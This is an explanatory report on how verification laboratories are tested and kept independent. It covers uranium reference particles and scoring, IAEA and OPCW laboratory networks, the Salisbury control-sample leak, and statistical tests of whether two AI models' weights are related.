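Laboratories have long been able to buy solutions of uranium with a certified isotope ratio. These solutions are good for checking bulk analysis, but they don't test whether an analyst can measure a single grain. That test requires reference particles. In 2011, Truyens and colleagues called the lack of such particles a significant drawback. The equivalent for a laboratory that examines AI models would be a model with a fully documented training history.

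The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, made the particles for the 2011 exercise at Geel in Belgium. It started with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Staff put a small glass vial of the certified gas into a closed chamber of moist air and broke it with a pin. The gas reacted with the water at once and formed solid particles:

UF₆ + 2 H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4 HF

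After about an hour, when the glass splinters and larger clumps had settled, staff slid six graphite discs into the bottom of the chamber for half a minute to catch the finer dust. They then heated the discs under a lamp to drive off most of the fluorine. Gas that leaks in a real plant forms dust in much the same way, so the particles are realistic. But their sizes vary. On one disc they averaged a third of a thousandth of a millimetre across, and many were much smaller or larger. The chamber also held only six discs at a time, so the JRC had to run it 13 times.

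Jülich, a German research centre, makes particles that are nearly all the same size, using a process described by Venchiarutti and colleagues. A machine pushes a uranium solution, diluted with water and alcohol, through a vibrating opening that breaks it into equal droplets. The droplets pass through a heater at 500°C, where the liquid evaporates and each droplet leaves a solid ball of uranium oxide about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Staff collect the balls on quartz, shake them off into alcohol with ultrasound, and drip the mixture onto carbon discs. One batch gave 110 discs with roughly 15,000 particles each. Fewer than 4 percent of the particles had double the normal mass.

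The particles have the same isotope ratio as the solution they came from, unless something contaminates them during production. This makes certification much easier, because a laboratory can measure a solution far more precisely than a single particle. The JRC measured the solution for Jülich's first certified batch, and the IAEA checked the result at Seibersdorf. The IAEA then washed particles off some of the finished discs, dissolved them, and found the same ratios.

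The amount of uranium in each particle was harder to determine. JRC staff worked under a microscope, using fine glass needles to move ten particles onto each metal filament. They added a known quantity of uranium-233, as in the bulk analysis of a swipe, and measured the mixture. They threw out 11 filaments because the added isotope had not mixed evenly with the sample. The IAEA made its own measurements with another type of mass spectrometer, and neither laboratory told the other its results until both had finished. The two laboratories' results agreed within their uncertainties.

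*Preparation and Certification of the Uranium Oxide Micro Particles IRMM-2329P* (Truyens, Dürr and colleagues, 2020) gives the certified ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 as 0.033902, with an uncertainty of 0.000012, or 0.04 percent. It gives the certified amount of uranium in each particle as 3.58 trillionths of a gram, with an uncertainty of 0.63 trillionths, or 18 percent. The material is therefore an excellent test of whether a laboratory can measure enrichment, but a much rougher test of whether it can measure the amount of uranium in a particle.

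Jülich has supplied the network with such microparticles since 2020, and two American laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River, joined it as suppliers in 2023. *PNNL Qualified to Produce Microparticles for IAEA* (Brim, 2023) reports that Pacific Northwest began work in 2017 and delivered its first acceptable set in 2019. It can now make particles to the size and isotopic composition the IAEA specifies. Savannah River needed more than six years of development and had help from Pacific Northwest and Los Alamos, another American laboratory. The three producers' experience is therefore not fully independent.

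A mistake in a reference material would be unusually hard to notice. Every laboratory that calibrated its instruments with the material would make the same error, and a comparison exercise that used it would score their wrong results as correct. Separate measurements by the JRC and the IAEA are a good but incomplete defence, because the certified ratios of the Jülich particles all depend on one older reference material, and any mistake in that material would carry over to the particles.

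Reference particles also lose some of their usefulness as secret tests once their composition is public. The JRC used the Jülich batch as the unknown sample in a comparison exercise, then listed it in its catalogue with the certified values. A laboratory that found grains with exactly the certified ratios on a coded cloth could guess that it had received a control. The IAEA therefore needs new compositions, not just more discs of the old one. The JRC has added at least one, described in *Preparation and Certification of the Uranium Oxide Micro Particle Reference Material IRMM-2331P* (Truyens, Neumeier and colleagues, 2021).

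### Scoring a result

Once a laboratory has measured a reference material, the organisers need a fair way to say how far off it was. A gap of 1 percent is poor work from a laboratory that claims to be accurate to 0.1 percent, and perfectly consistent with a claim of 2 percent. The zeta score takes this into account:

zeta = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(u_lab² + u_ref²)

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the certified value, and the two u's are their standard uncertainties, each roughly one standard deviation. The square root combines them into the uncertainty of the difference, so zeta compares the actual difference with the difference one should expect. Organisers usually ignore the sign. They call a score of up to 2 satisfactory, between 2 and 3 questionable, and above 3 unsatisfactory. If both uncertainties are right, chance alone produces a score above 2 about 5 percent of the time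 and above 3 about 0.3 percent of the time.

Suppose the certified ratio is 0.007250, with a standard uncertainty of 0.000002, and a laboratory reports 0.007260 with an uncertainty of 0.000004. The gap is 0.000010 and the combined uncertainty is about 0.0000045, so zeta is 2.2, which is questionable. If the laboratory had reported the same ratio with an uncertainty of 0.00001, the combined uncertainty would have been about 0.0000102 and zeta would have been 1.0, a comfortable pass. The laboratory would have passed by claiming less precision, without measuring any better.

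Two other scores are common. The z score divides the gap by a tolerance, σ, that the organisers choose:

z = (x_lab − x_ref) / σ

The z score also has limits of 2 and 3, but it does not take the laboratory's own uncertainty into account. With the tolerance of 0.5 percent from the 2011 exercise, z is about 0.3 in both versions of the example, because the result is only 0.14 percent too high. The third score, E_n, has the same form as zeta but uses expanded uncertainties, which are usually twice the standard ones and cover about 95 percent of cases. Its limit is 1. E_n is 1.1 in the first version of the example and 0.5 in the second, so it leads to the same verdicts as zeta.

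Using z and zeta together catches more mistakes than using either alone, but a laboratory can still pass both with a useless result. In 2011, a laboratory reported a ratio of 0.009, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.005, for a material whose certified ratio was 0.00907. It passed with a z score of 1.6 and a zeta score of 0.03. But its range, from 0.004 to 0.014, includes depleted, natural and slightly enriched uranium, so an inspector could not tell from the result which of these the material was.

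Organisers therefore have to check the uncertainty a laboratory reports. They can set a ceiling, such as the 1 percent the IAEA wants from the network for the main uranium ratio. They can also compare the reported uncertainty with how much the laboratory's repeat measurements vary. If ten grains of the same material give nearly identical ratios and the laboratory claims an uncertainty of 50 percent, it should have to explain why.

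### What the comparison exercises found

The exercises belong to the Nuclear Signatures Interlaboratory Measurement Evaluation Programme (NUSIMEP), which the JRC set up in 1996. Laboratories outside the IAEA's network can take part, and the JRC does not disclose which results belong to which participant.

The JRC ran its first exercise on particles, NUSIMEP-6, in 2008. Fifteen institutes reported results, seven of them from the network. Each received one disc of particles close to natural uranium and measured it by its usual method. They did well on the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 but had trouble with uranium-236. The JRC's main report, *NUSIMEP-6*, lists uranium-234 among the successes, while a JRC conference paper with the same title, *NUSIMEP-6* (2009), lists it among the difficulties.

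In the harder 2011 exercise, NUSIMEP-7, each laboratory received two discs. One held particles of a single material with slightly more uranium-235 than natural uranium has. The other held a mixture of that material and a second one that contained about 3.3 percent uranium-235. The laboratories had to work out which disc was which and measure ten particles of each material. Twenty-four participants registered, and 17 sent in results. They came from 14 institutes, because an institute that used two methods had to register twice. Seven of the 14 institutes were in the network.

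| Material and ratio | Results scored | Satisfactory z | Satisfactory zeta | Satisfactory on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single material, 235/238 | 17 | 47% | 53% | 5 |
| Single material, 234/238 | 12 | 67% | 83% | 8 |
| Single material, 236/238 | 11 | 73% | 73% | 8 |
| Mixture, first material, 235/238 | 17 | 41% | 65% | 5 |
| Mixture, first material, 234/238 | 11 | 55% | 91% | 6 |
| Mixture, first material, 236/238 | 10 | 80% | 70% | 7 |
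| Mixture, second material, 235/238 | 17 | 35% | 35% | 3 |
| Mixture, second material, 234/238 | 11 | 82% | 82% | 8 |
| Mixture, second material, 236/238 | 11 | 82% | 73% | 7 |

The major ratio is the easiest to measure, but it looks like the hardest in these figures, mostly because the tolerances differed. The tolerance was 0.5 percent for uranium-235, 2.5 percent for uranium-234 and 50 percent for uranium-236. One laboratory reported nearly twice the true amount of uranium-236 in the single material and still got a satisfactory z score of 1.8. Measuring the rarer isotopes was also optional, so some weaker laboratories may have left them out. In NUSIMEP-6, the tolerance for the major ratio had been 1 percent. By that standard, 11 of the 17 results for the single material would have been satisfactory, rather than eight.

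The zeta scores are more worrying, because they depend on the uncertainty each laboratory claimed for its own result. If all 17 had judged their uncertainty correctly, about one should have scored above 2 on the major ratio of the single material, but eight did. Some of those eight results were far from the true value, while others were close but came with too small an uncertainty. One laboratory was only 0.5 percent off, which gave it a satisfactory z score of 1.0, but it claimed such a small uncertainty that its zeta score was 7.3. Another was 2.7 percent off and had a z score of 5.4, but it passed on zeta with 0.9 because it reported a large uncertainty. An evaluator would do better with both accurate measurements and realistic estimates of their uncertainty.

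Truyens and colleagues asked the participants how they had estimated their uncertainties. About two thirds had followed the international guides. Some of the others had used only the variation among their repeat measurements. That method leaves out any error that affects every repeat equally, such as a badly calibrated instrument, so it tends to make a laboratory overconfident.

One laboratory reported a major ratio for the single material that was more than three times too high, but all three of its ratios for that material were within about 7 percent of the true values for the second material on the other disc. The simplest explanation is that somebody confused the two discs or their results, so the measurement itself may not have been at fault. With coded samples, a mistake like that could put one country's uranium results in another country's file.

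Truyens and colleagues summarised the scores for all participants together, including some that worked in fields such as cosmochemistry or metrology, so the scores do not show how good the IAEA's network was. Three laboratories used a large and very precise type of mass spectrometer, and their isotope ratios were all close to the certified values. The overall pass rate therefore probably understates what the IAEA could expect from its best-equipped members.

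In another way the test was too easy. One participant estimated that a disc carried more than 50,000 particles, and another estimated 170,000 on one disc and 150,000 on the other. The organisers had put only uranium particles on the discs, whereas on a real swipe an analyst may have to pick out a few enriched grains from cotton fibres and ordinary dust. Specialists who met at the IAEA in October 2011 asked for future samples with added dust and a third material much scarcer than the others. A laboratory could get a perfect score in NUSIMEP-7 and still be bad at finding rare particles, the skill that matters most for detecting undeclared enrichment.

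Laboratories seem to do better at bulk analysis. In NUSIMEP-8, they received a very dilute solution of uranium and plutonium made from dissolved reactor fuel. Nineteen laboratories reported results, ten of them from the network. Jakopič and colleagues found the results satisfactory overall and in line with the IAEA's quality goals for environmental samples. However, because the sample was already a solution, the laboratories did not have to burn a cloth and dissolve the ash, a stage at which contamination can easily get in.

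NUSIMEP-9 tested particle analysis again, this time with the uniform particles from Jülich. *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) reports that 30 laboratories registered, six more than in 2011. Each received one disc with a single material and had to measure ten particles. According to the Joint Research Centre's *NUSIMEP-9* (2018), laboratories now had to measure all three isotope ratios and could no longer leave out the ones they found difficult. They could also choose to measure the mass of uranium in each particle. Because each disc held only one material, the exercise again did not test whether laboratories could find a rare particle among many others.

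The IAEA still sees particle analysis as a weak point. In January 2026 it named 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support. One is assuring the quality of the network's sample analysis, "specifically particle analysis", with suitable control methods and certified reference materials. Another is increasing the network's capacity, partly by qualifying new laboratories. The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but relies heavily on voluntary contributions to develop capabilities like these. Much of that support comes from governments whose laboratories the agency has to check.

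## Can laboratories that belong to governments give independent results?

The British government helps to produce the IAEA's evidence, has helped to pay for one of its laboratories and can often vote on the outcome. According to the UK government's *UK Safeguards Support for the IAEA* (2014), Britain analysed 22 inspection samples for the agency in 2013/14 and gave €400,000 towards the new laboratory for nuclear material at Seibersdorf. Britain also has nuclear weapons, and it normally sits on the Board of Governors, which decides what to do when a state breaks its promises.

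This doesn't mean that British analysts have ever falsified a result. But a state under suspicion can always object that the evidence came from a rival's laboratory, and the network's membership gives that objection some weight. All five of the NPT's nuclear powers have laboratories in the network, and most of the American ones belong to the Department of Energy, which also maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Of the 13 countries with a laboratory, ten are the United States and nine of its military allies in NATO, Asia and the Pacific. That list won't reassure the Iranian government, and the American government may have similar doubts about the laboratories in Russia and China.

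### What a government could do with its laboratory

A government could use its laboratory to hide or invent evidence, learn other states' secrets, or pressure the IAEA by refusing to work. The agency protects itself with coded samples, parallel analysis by a second laboratory, blind control samples and its own laboratory at Seibersdorf. Some of these threats are much harder to defend against than others.

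A state that secretly enriches uranium might want its own laboratory to report nothing unusual, but the laboratory can help only if it receives the incriminating cloth swipe. The IAEA knows where each swipe comes from and decides which laboratory gets it, so it can send that state's swipes abroad. Even if the IAEA assigned each swipe at random to one of the 16 outside laboratories that handle environmental samples, a state with one laboratory would have a 1 in 16 chance of receiving any particular swipe and a 1 in 256 chance of receiving both of two incriminating ones.

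The state could ask an ally's laboratory for help, but the ally's analysts see only code numbers. If they can't tell which samples are the state's, they have to falsify many results, and the blind controls will probably expose them. Suppose a laboratory hides half the enriched uranium it finds. If the IAEA sends it five spiked samples that carry plenty of enriched particles, the chance that it reports all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

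This defence fails if an analyst recognises the uranium from a particular plant, because the laboratory can then hide that result and report every control honestly. To catch this, the IAEA would need controls that resemble the material the laboratory wants to protect. For example, it could send a spare swipe from a plant in the laboratory's own country, after another laboratory has analysed a replicate of that swipe.

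Parallel analysis is a weaker check on laboratories that hide evidence than it seems. When a surface holds only a few enriched particles, an honest laboratory may receive none, so a dishonest one can report a clean cloth and plausibly blame chance. That excuse becomes less believable with repetition. Suppose two equally good laboratories have analysed many pairs of replicates, and in 20 of those pairs exactly one of them reported enriched uranium. If both are honest, each should have missed it about ten times, and the chance that a particular laboratory missed it 16 or more times is only 0.6 percent. But the agency would need many parallel measurements to see such a pattern, and it would first have to rule out that one laboratory has a worse instrument.

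Inventing evidence is riskier than hiding it. Because the cloths are coded, a laboratory that adds enriched grains to one may be accusing a friendly state or contaminating a blank. The grains also need a believable mixture of the rarer isotopes. Most importantly, the accused state will protest, and the IAEA will check replicates and probably send inspectors back. Hardly anyone asks for a second look at a clean result, so a false one is more likely to go undetected.

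Requiring two laboratories to agree reduces the risk of a false finding but increases the risk that a true one is blocked. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 5 percent chance of giving in to pressure from its government. If the IAEA acted only when both reported enriched uranium, the chance that at least one would block a true finding would be about 10 percent, and the chance that both would support a false one would be 0.25 percent. If it acted on either report alone, the two figures would be reversed. Having evaluators judge each case avoids this trade-off, but the inspected state then has to trust the evaluators.

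Laboratories in allied states may also give in to the same pressure, which makes their agreement less valuable. When an American and a British laboratory find the same thing, they rule out contamination in one laboratory as the cause, but a suspicious government may still dismiss the finding because both laboratories belong to the same political camp. A finding shared by an American and a Chinese laboratory would be harder to dismiss.

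The defences are weakest against a government that wants to learn from the samples. Its laboratory has to find out what the dust contains, and dust from an enrichment plant can reveal how the plant works. The code hides the plant's name, but a government with good intelligence may be able to guess it. Parallel analysis makes the problem worse because a second government sees the results. Only analysis inside the agency keeps the results away from national laboratories.

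### The agency's own instrument

In 2011 the IAEA became better able to do such analyses itself. A 2012 IAEA fact sheet describes a clean-room extension at Seibersdorf, completed early that year, and a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer that came into service there. Instruments of this large, precise type gave consistently good isotope ratios in the 2011 comparison exercise. The spectrometer measures individual uranium particles, and the agency hoped to validate it later for plutonium as well.

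With its own instrument, the IAEA can check a surprising particle result on a replicate swipe without asking another government, and it can keep the most sensitive samples in-house. Both abilities would help against all the abuses described so far, including spying.

By Balsley and colleagues' figures, Seibersdorf can analyse at most about 120 environmental samples a year. If it used all of that capacity to repeat other laboratories' work, it could check only one sample in five. The outside laboratories would have to analyse all 600 samples, and they are already struggling with their present share.

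### More samples than the network can handle

The number of environmental samples may have doubled in a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year, though the 2012 fact sheet gives more than 400, which would make the increase at most one half. The network barely grew over that decade, and by 2024 results took about a month longer than in 2019. The fact sheet also lists about 600 samples of nuclear material, for a total of roughly 1,000, and Xinhua reports nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds for 2025. If the agency counted the same way each time, the total has hardly changed, but environmental samples make up more of it. That would explain the strain on the outside laboratories, since Seibersdorf handles nearly all of the nuclear material itself.

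A shortage of laboratory time also weakens the safeguards against government influence, because control samples and parallel measurements take time that could be spent on real samples. Suppose the outside laboratories analyse 480 samples a year. A parallel analysis of one sample in four and a blank for every ten samples would require another 168 analyses, an increase of 35 percent. An agency with a backlog will be tempted to do fewer of these checks. It will also have less freedom to choose which two governments' laboratories analyse samples from the same site.

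Late results are a problem in themselves. If a swipe sample points to undeclared enrichment, each month of delay gives the state more time to clean the building before inspectors return.

The IAEA has asked its existing laboratories to take more samples and is looking for new ones, especially for bulk analysis and for uranium particles. Neither measure will help quickly. A new laboratory takes years to qualify, and if it then took 30 samples a year, roughly the present average, it would handle only 5 percent of the total. In its list of priorities for January 2026, the IAEA also asks for help with replacing critical instruments on time and delivering results quickly for urgent samples.

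All of these measures need money or equipment, and the agency's regular budget has little room for them. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps the total unchanged in nominal terms despite rising demand, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. The unfunded part of the verification programme had already grown from €45.7 million in 2018–2019 to €69.1 million in 2022–2023, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*.

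Governments fill much of this gap, which gives them influence that codes and controls can't prevent. A government can hurt the agency without its laboratory falsifying anything, by cutting the laboratory's budget, giving priority to national work or leaving an old instrument unrepaired. The IAEA would find it hard to tell whether the reason was political pressure or just saving money. The agency wants to make contributions more predictable by finding donors who will commit to particular areas, such as laboratories, for longer periods. It is also exploring a fund that could take money from companies. That would make it less dependent on governments, though a contribution from the nuclear industry would raise its own questions about independence.

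More capacity at Seibersdorf would most directly reduce the agency's dependence on governments. But both remedies that Balsley and colleagues describe rely on national laboratories, so the agency is responding to its shortage by spreading its dependence over more governments. This is still an improvement if the new members come from states outside the main alliances, because the agency can then more easily replace any one laboratory and pair laboratories that have little reason to collude.

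### Chemical weapons and the test ban

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar problem. It checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and sends samples to "designated" national laboratories, some of which belong to defence ministries.

The OPCW's published rules for these laboratories are stricter than the IAEA's. At least once a year, a laboratory must take a proficiency test in which it finds and identifies traces of chemicals relevant to the Convention. To be eligible for real samples, it needs three As, or two As and a B, from the OPCW in its most recent tests. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't in the sample fails the test. If its grades fall too low, the OPCW suspends it and sends it no real samples until it does well again. The OPCW can also withdraw a laboratory's designation.

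The OPCW also publishes the list of designated laboratories and marks those under suspension. The IAEA does not appear to publish anything comparable. Public grades help outsiders judge a laboratory's competence, but they are poor evidence of its honesty because its staff know when they are being tested.

The Convention offers more protection against dishonesty. At least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample sent off site. The inspected state may also keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, so if a designated laboratory invents a finding, the state can have its own chemists test the material and can use their results to contest the finding.

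The portion of a sample that the state keeps doesn't help expose a laboratory that hides evidence in the state's favour, because the state won't complain. The state can also test its portion to learn what the inspectors will find and prepare an explanation.

Such a right would work less well for swipes, because a few enriched particles may all end up on one cloth. If the IAEA left a replicate with the inspected state, the state's laboratory might truthfully report that the replicate was clean, which would not help settle the dispute.

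The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has a third arrangement. Its monitoring stations already collect radioactive particles from the air on filters, and 16 laboratories in 16 countries support them. The laboratories work for a fee and need certification based on an ISO standard that many IAEA laboratories also meet. When a filter carries a mixture of isotopes that could come from a nuclear explosion, two laboratories each analyse part of the filter.

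Countries negotiated the list of laboratories and wrote it into the treaty, with no more than one laboratory per country. This spreads influence more evenly than in the IAEA's network, but it also makes the list hard to change if more samples arrive. Member states can also see the stations' data, which makes it difficult for one laboratory to hide an unusual reading. The IAEA could hardly be as open, because its swipe samples come from inside plants whose operators have secrets to protect, while the stations sample outdoor air.

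### The control sample from Salisbury

A dispute in 2018 tested how well the OPCW's precautions would stand up to a challenge from a powerful member. On 4 March, somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok agent, one of a group that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

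An OPCW team investigated at Britain's request. Two designated laboratories analysed samples from the three people in hospital and two other laboratories analysed environmental samples, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on the affair. A British statement to the OPCW adds that all four laboratories detected the nerve agent. On 12 April the OPCW published a summary that confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not state who had made it.

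Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have seen the findings of one of the laboratories, which he named as Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. TASS's *Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson* reports that he said the samples contained a chemical called BZ and its precursors, the substances used to make it. The broadcaster RFE/RL dates the report he cited to 27 March. Lavrov said that the United States, Britain and other NATO members had held BZ in their arsenals and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever developed it. He asked why the OPCW had left BZ out of its report.

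The claim was misleading even on the chemistry. The Trench points out that BZ is a drug that disorients its victims, not a nerve agent, and that the Soviet Union had its own variant, Substance 78. Lavrov had also confirmed that the samples contained A-234, a Novichok agent. Russian media and officials still took up the BZ story, which suggested a Western culprit.

Spiez's spokesman, Andreas Bucher, told TASS on 16 April that a contract with the OPCW required confidentiality and that the laboratory could "not say, or confirm or deny anything". Only the OPCW could answer Lavrov, and it did so at a meeting of its Executive Council on 18 April, four days after his speech.

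In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü explained that the precursor of BZ came from a control sample, which the organisation's own laboratory had prepared as a routine quality check. The precursor had nothing to do with the material from Salisbury, and two designated laboratories had correctly reported it. *Salisbury attack*, an article in The Independent, adds that the OPCW also sent a blank sample.

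Üzümcü's explanation accounts for the precursor but not for BZ itself, which Lavrov said was also present. Üzümcü said the laboratories had identified no other chemical. If the OPCW's account is right, Lavrov's source must have been wrong or incomplete on this point. *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano* (Olivieri Lozano, 2018) gives the Swiss government's view that a report from Spiez would not have contained the kind of language Lavrov quoted, but it does not confirm that Spiez took part.

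It is also unclear how Lavrov got his information. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quotes the British ambassador, Peter Wilson, as saying that the Russians were either hacking the laboratories or "making stuff up". An insider may also have passed the report on, since Lavrov, according to TASS, said that the information had come on condition of anonymity. Spying is plausible too, as *Salisbury attack* describes how the authorities stopped alleged Russian spies on their way to Spiez with espionage equipment and sent them home.

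The argument continued after the explanation. At the same meeting, the Russian ambassador, Shulgin (2018), opened *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* by comparing a lie to a snowball that grows as it rolls. The next day, Russia's foreign ministry was still expressing scepticism about the investigation (The Moscow Times, 2018).

### When a control result leaks

As a quality check, the control sample had worked, because the OPCW had sent a known substance and two laboratories had found it. The problem arose when someone outside the organisation used the result without the key that showed which sample was the control.

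A blind control is made to look like a real sample, so the laboratory's report on it also looks real. The more closely the control resembles a real sample, the more convincing a leaked result will be. The analysts can't expose the misuse because they don't know which samples were controls, and in this case they weren't allowed to speak either. Only the organisation that knows which samples were controls can correct the claim, and it is also the organisation under attack. To do this, the OPCW had to reveal what the control contained, and so lost some of the secrecy that future controls depend on.

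The choice of substance made things worse, because the precursor of a chemical from NATO arsenals supported Lavrov's story. A leaked result from a blank would have been useless to him. An inspectorate can to some extent avoid substances that point to one side in a dispute, but a test of whether laboratories miss chemical weapons has to contain something that looks like one.

Labelling samples with code numbers did little to hide their origin in the Salisbury case, because a laboratory that received samples from the OPCW that spring would have had little doubt where they came from. Code numbers work better for the IAEA, whose laboratories receive swipes from many countries. A leaked report of highly enriched uranium on a spiked cloth would not show which state it concerned. But the leaker could name any state, and the agency might then have to disclose that the cloth was a control, or say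 where it really came from.

An inspectorate could prepare for such an attack by writing down what each control contains before it sends out any samples, and leaving the list in sealed envelopes with several governments. It could also add a long random number to the list and publish a cryptographic hash of the whole text, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash or write a different text with the same hash. When the inspectorate later revealed the list, everyone could check that it had not invented the control after the leak.

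The OPCW may have had something close to this. Üzümcü said the laboratories' findings on the precursor were in "the report". If he meant the full report to member states, dated 12 April, the OPCW had recorded the control result two days before Lavrov spoke.

Such a record proves that the control existed, but not that the real samples were free of BZ. To check that, a sceptical state would want to see the laboratories' own reports, which the OPCW withholds from member states to protect the laboratories' identities. Removing the names might not be enough, because the Swiss government was confident it could tell from the wording alone that the quotation was not from Spiez. If a laboratory's style is that distinctive, a careful reader could use it to work out which laboratory wrote a genuine report.

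## What can a laboratory learn from the weights of an AI model?

A laboratory can read a model's size and design directly from a file of its weights. It can also test whether the model descends from another one, and the best tests have made few mistakes on models that nobody had disguised. The weights give much weaker evidence about the training data. The amount of computing used in training is even harder to work out, though an agreement on training runs would probably depend on it.

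### Size and architecture

A file of weights contains tables of numbers, called matrices, with the name and dimensions of each. In most language models, the matrices belong to a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which relates fragments of text, called tokens, to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

A laboratory can count a model's weights by multiplying the dimensions of each matrix and adding the results. Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, has 32 blocks, and the feed-forward part of each has three matrices of 14,336 by 4,096 numbers. The feed-forward parts therefore contain 176 million weights per block and 5.6 billion in all. The attention parts and the vocabulary tables bring the total to about 8 billion. The count has no measurement error, so two laboratories should agree exactly.

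A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The computation needed to train it depends on the number of weights used for each token, not the total. The weight file shows how many experts there are, but the number used for each token is usually set in a separate configuration file, so the laboratory needs that file too.

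A laboratory can detect a crude false declaration from a model's size alone, such as when a developer declares a 200-billion-weight model as a 70-billion-weight one. But a developer who passes off a new model as a fine-tuned version of a declared one can easily give it the same dimensions, so the laboratory has to compare the values of the two models' weights to check the claim.

### Testing whether two models are related

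*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares the weights of two models. It relies on the fact that pretraining starts from random numbers and fine-tuning does not. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. This holds if the models were trained from separate random starting weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's answers.

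The test uses the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers. Each unit combines the incoming numbers using its own row of weights and passes on the result. The units have positions only because a file has to store them in some order. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, would not change the model's answers.

Training doesn't favour any position either. At the random start, all units draw their weights from the same distribution, and the usual training algorithms then apply the same rule to each of them. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same finished units in that different order. Every order of the finished units was therefore equally likely. (This would not hold for an algorithm that, say, trained the first hundred units faster than the rest.)

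Fine-tuning keeps the order it inherits. Unit 5 of the new model grows out of unit 5 of the old one and usually still resembles it. In an independent model, unit 5 has no more in common with the other model's unit 5 than with its unit 900. A laboratory can check which is the case as follows:

1. Compare each unit of model A with the unit in the same position in model B, and combine the results into one similarity score.
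2. Shuffle the units of model A at random and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 scores from shuffled copies.
4. Count how many of them are at least as high as the original score.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that score at least as high) / 100

If the models are independent, the original order is just one more random order, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99 shuffled copies. If it does beat them all, p is 0.01, and either the models are related or something rather unlikely has happened. A laboratory can run this test without training a new model.

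By this method, a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version, in which a computer pairs each unit of one model with a similar unit of the other. For independent models, the resulting list of partners is in random order. For related ones, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, and a standard formula gives the probability of so much order arising by chance. Each block yields its own p-value, and the results from all 32 blocks combine into one figure:

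X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₃₂)

The larger X is, the stronger the evidence. If every block had a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence by itself, X would be about 147, and the combined p-value would be about 2 in 100 million.

### Results on known families

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 open-weight models with the same architecture as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama models. According to public documentation, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related. All 69 had extremely small p-values. In the examples with Llama 2, the values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number an ordinary computer program can handle. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had unremarkable values between 0.16 and 0.60.

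The relationship was still detectable after a lot of further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and the test still linked the two. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, came from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

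Two models might also look related because their developers trained them in the same way. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, the fast test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, showing no sign of a relationship. However, the researchers stopped training at 18 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the number used to train Llama 2.

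A developer can defeat the test by deliberately altering the file, without making the model any worse. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that is harder to defeat and can compare models with different architectures. It identified the blocks of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in a smaller model. There is no mathematical guarantee that the second test's output behaves like a p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be.

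Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both derive from a third. A high p-value does not prove that two models are independent, because someone may have hidden the relationship.

### How often the methods go wrong

Two other papers report error rates on different collections of models. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method of the same name on 60 pairs of related models and 90 pairs of unrelated ones. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) tests its method, MDIR, on a public collection called LeaFBench. Both papers compare their methods with older ones, including HuRef, REEF and PDF. HuRef compares products of weight matrices, and REEF compares the models' internal responses to the same text. PDF compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, and was later central to a dispute over a Chinese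 model.

The table gives the share of related pairs that each method detected when the researchers allowed false alarms on no more than 1 percent of unrelated pairs.

| Method | Zeng and colleagues' pairs | LeaFBench |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 30% | 63% |
| HuRef | 87% | 94% |
| PDF | not tested | 99% |
| AWM | 100% | not tested |
| MDIR | not tested | 100% |

REEF did twice as well on one collection as on the other, so a method's error rate depends on the models it is tested on. REEF was also prone to false alarms. On a similarity scale of 0 to 100, it scored some unrelated pairs above 95, whereas AWM scored none of them above 1.5.

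The inventors of the methods reported the two perfect scores themselves, and the collections they tested are small. By the rule used earlier for blank samples, a method that raises no false alarms on 90 unrelated pairs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. That figure is optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues formed the 90 pairs from only 20 models, so the pairs are not independent trials. MDIR produces a p-value, which can be far smaller than any error rate measured on a few dozen models, but the p-value is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold.

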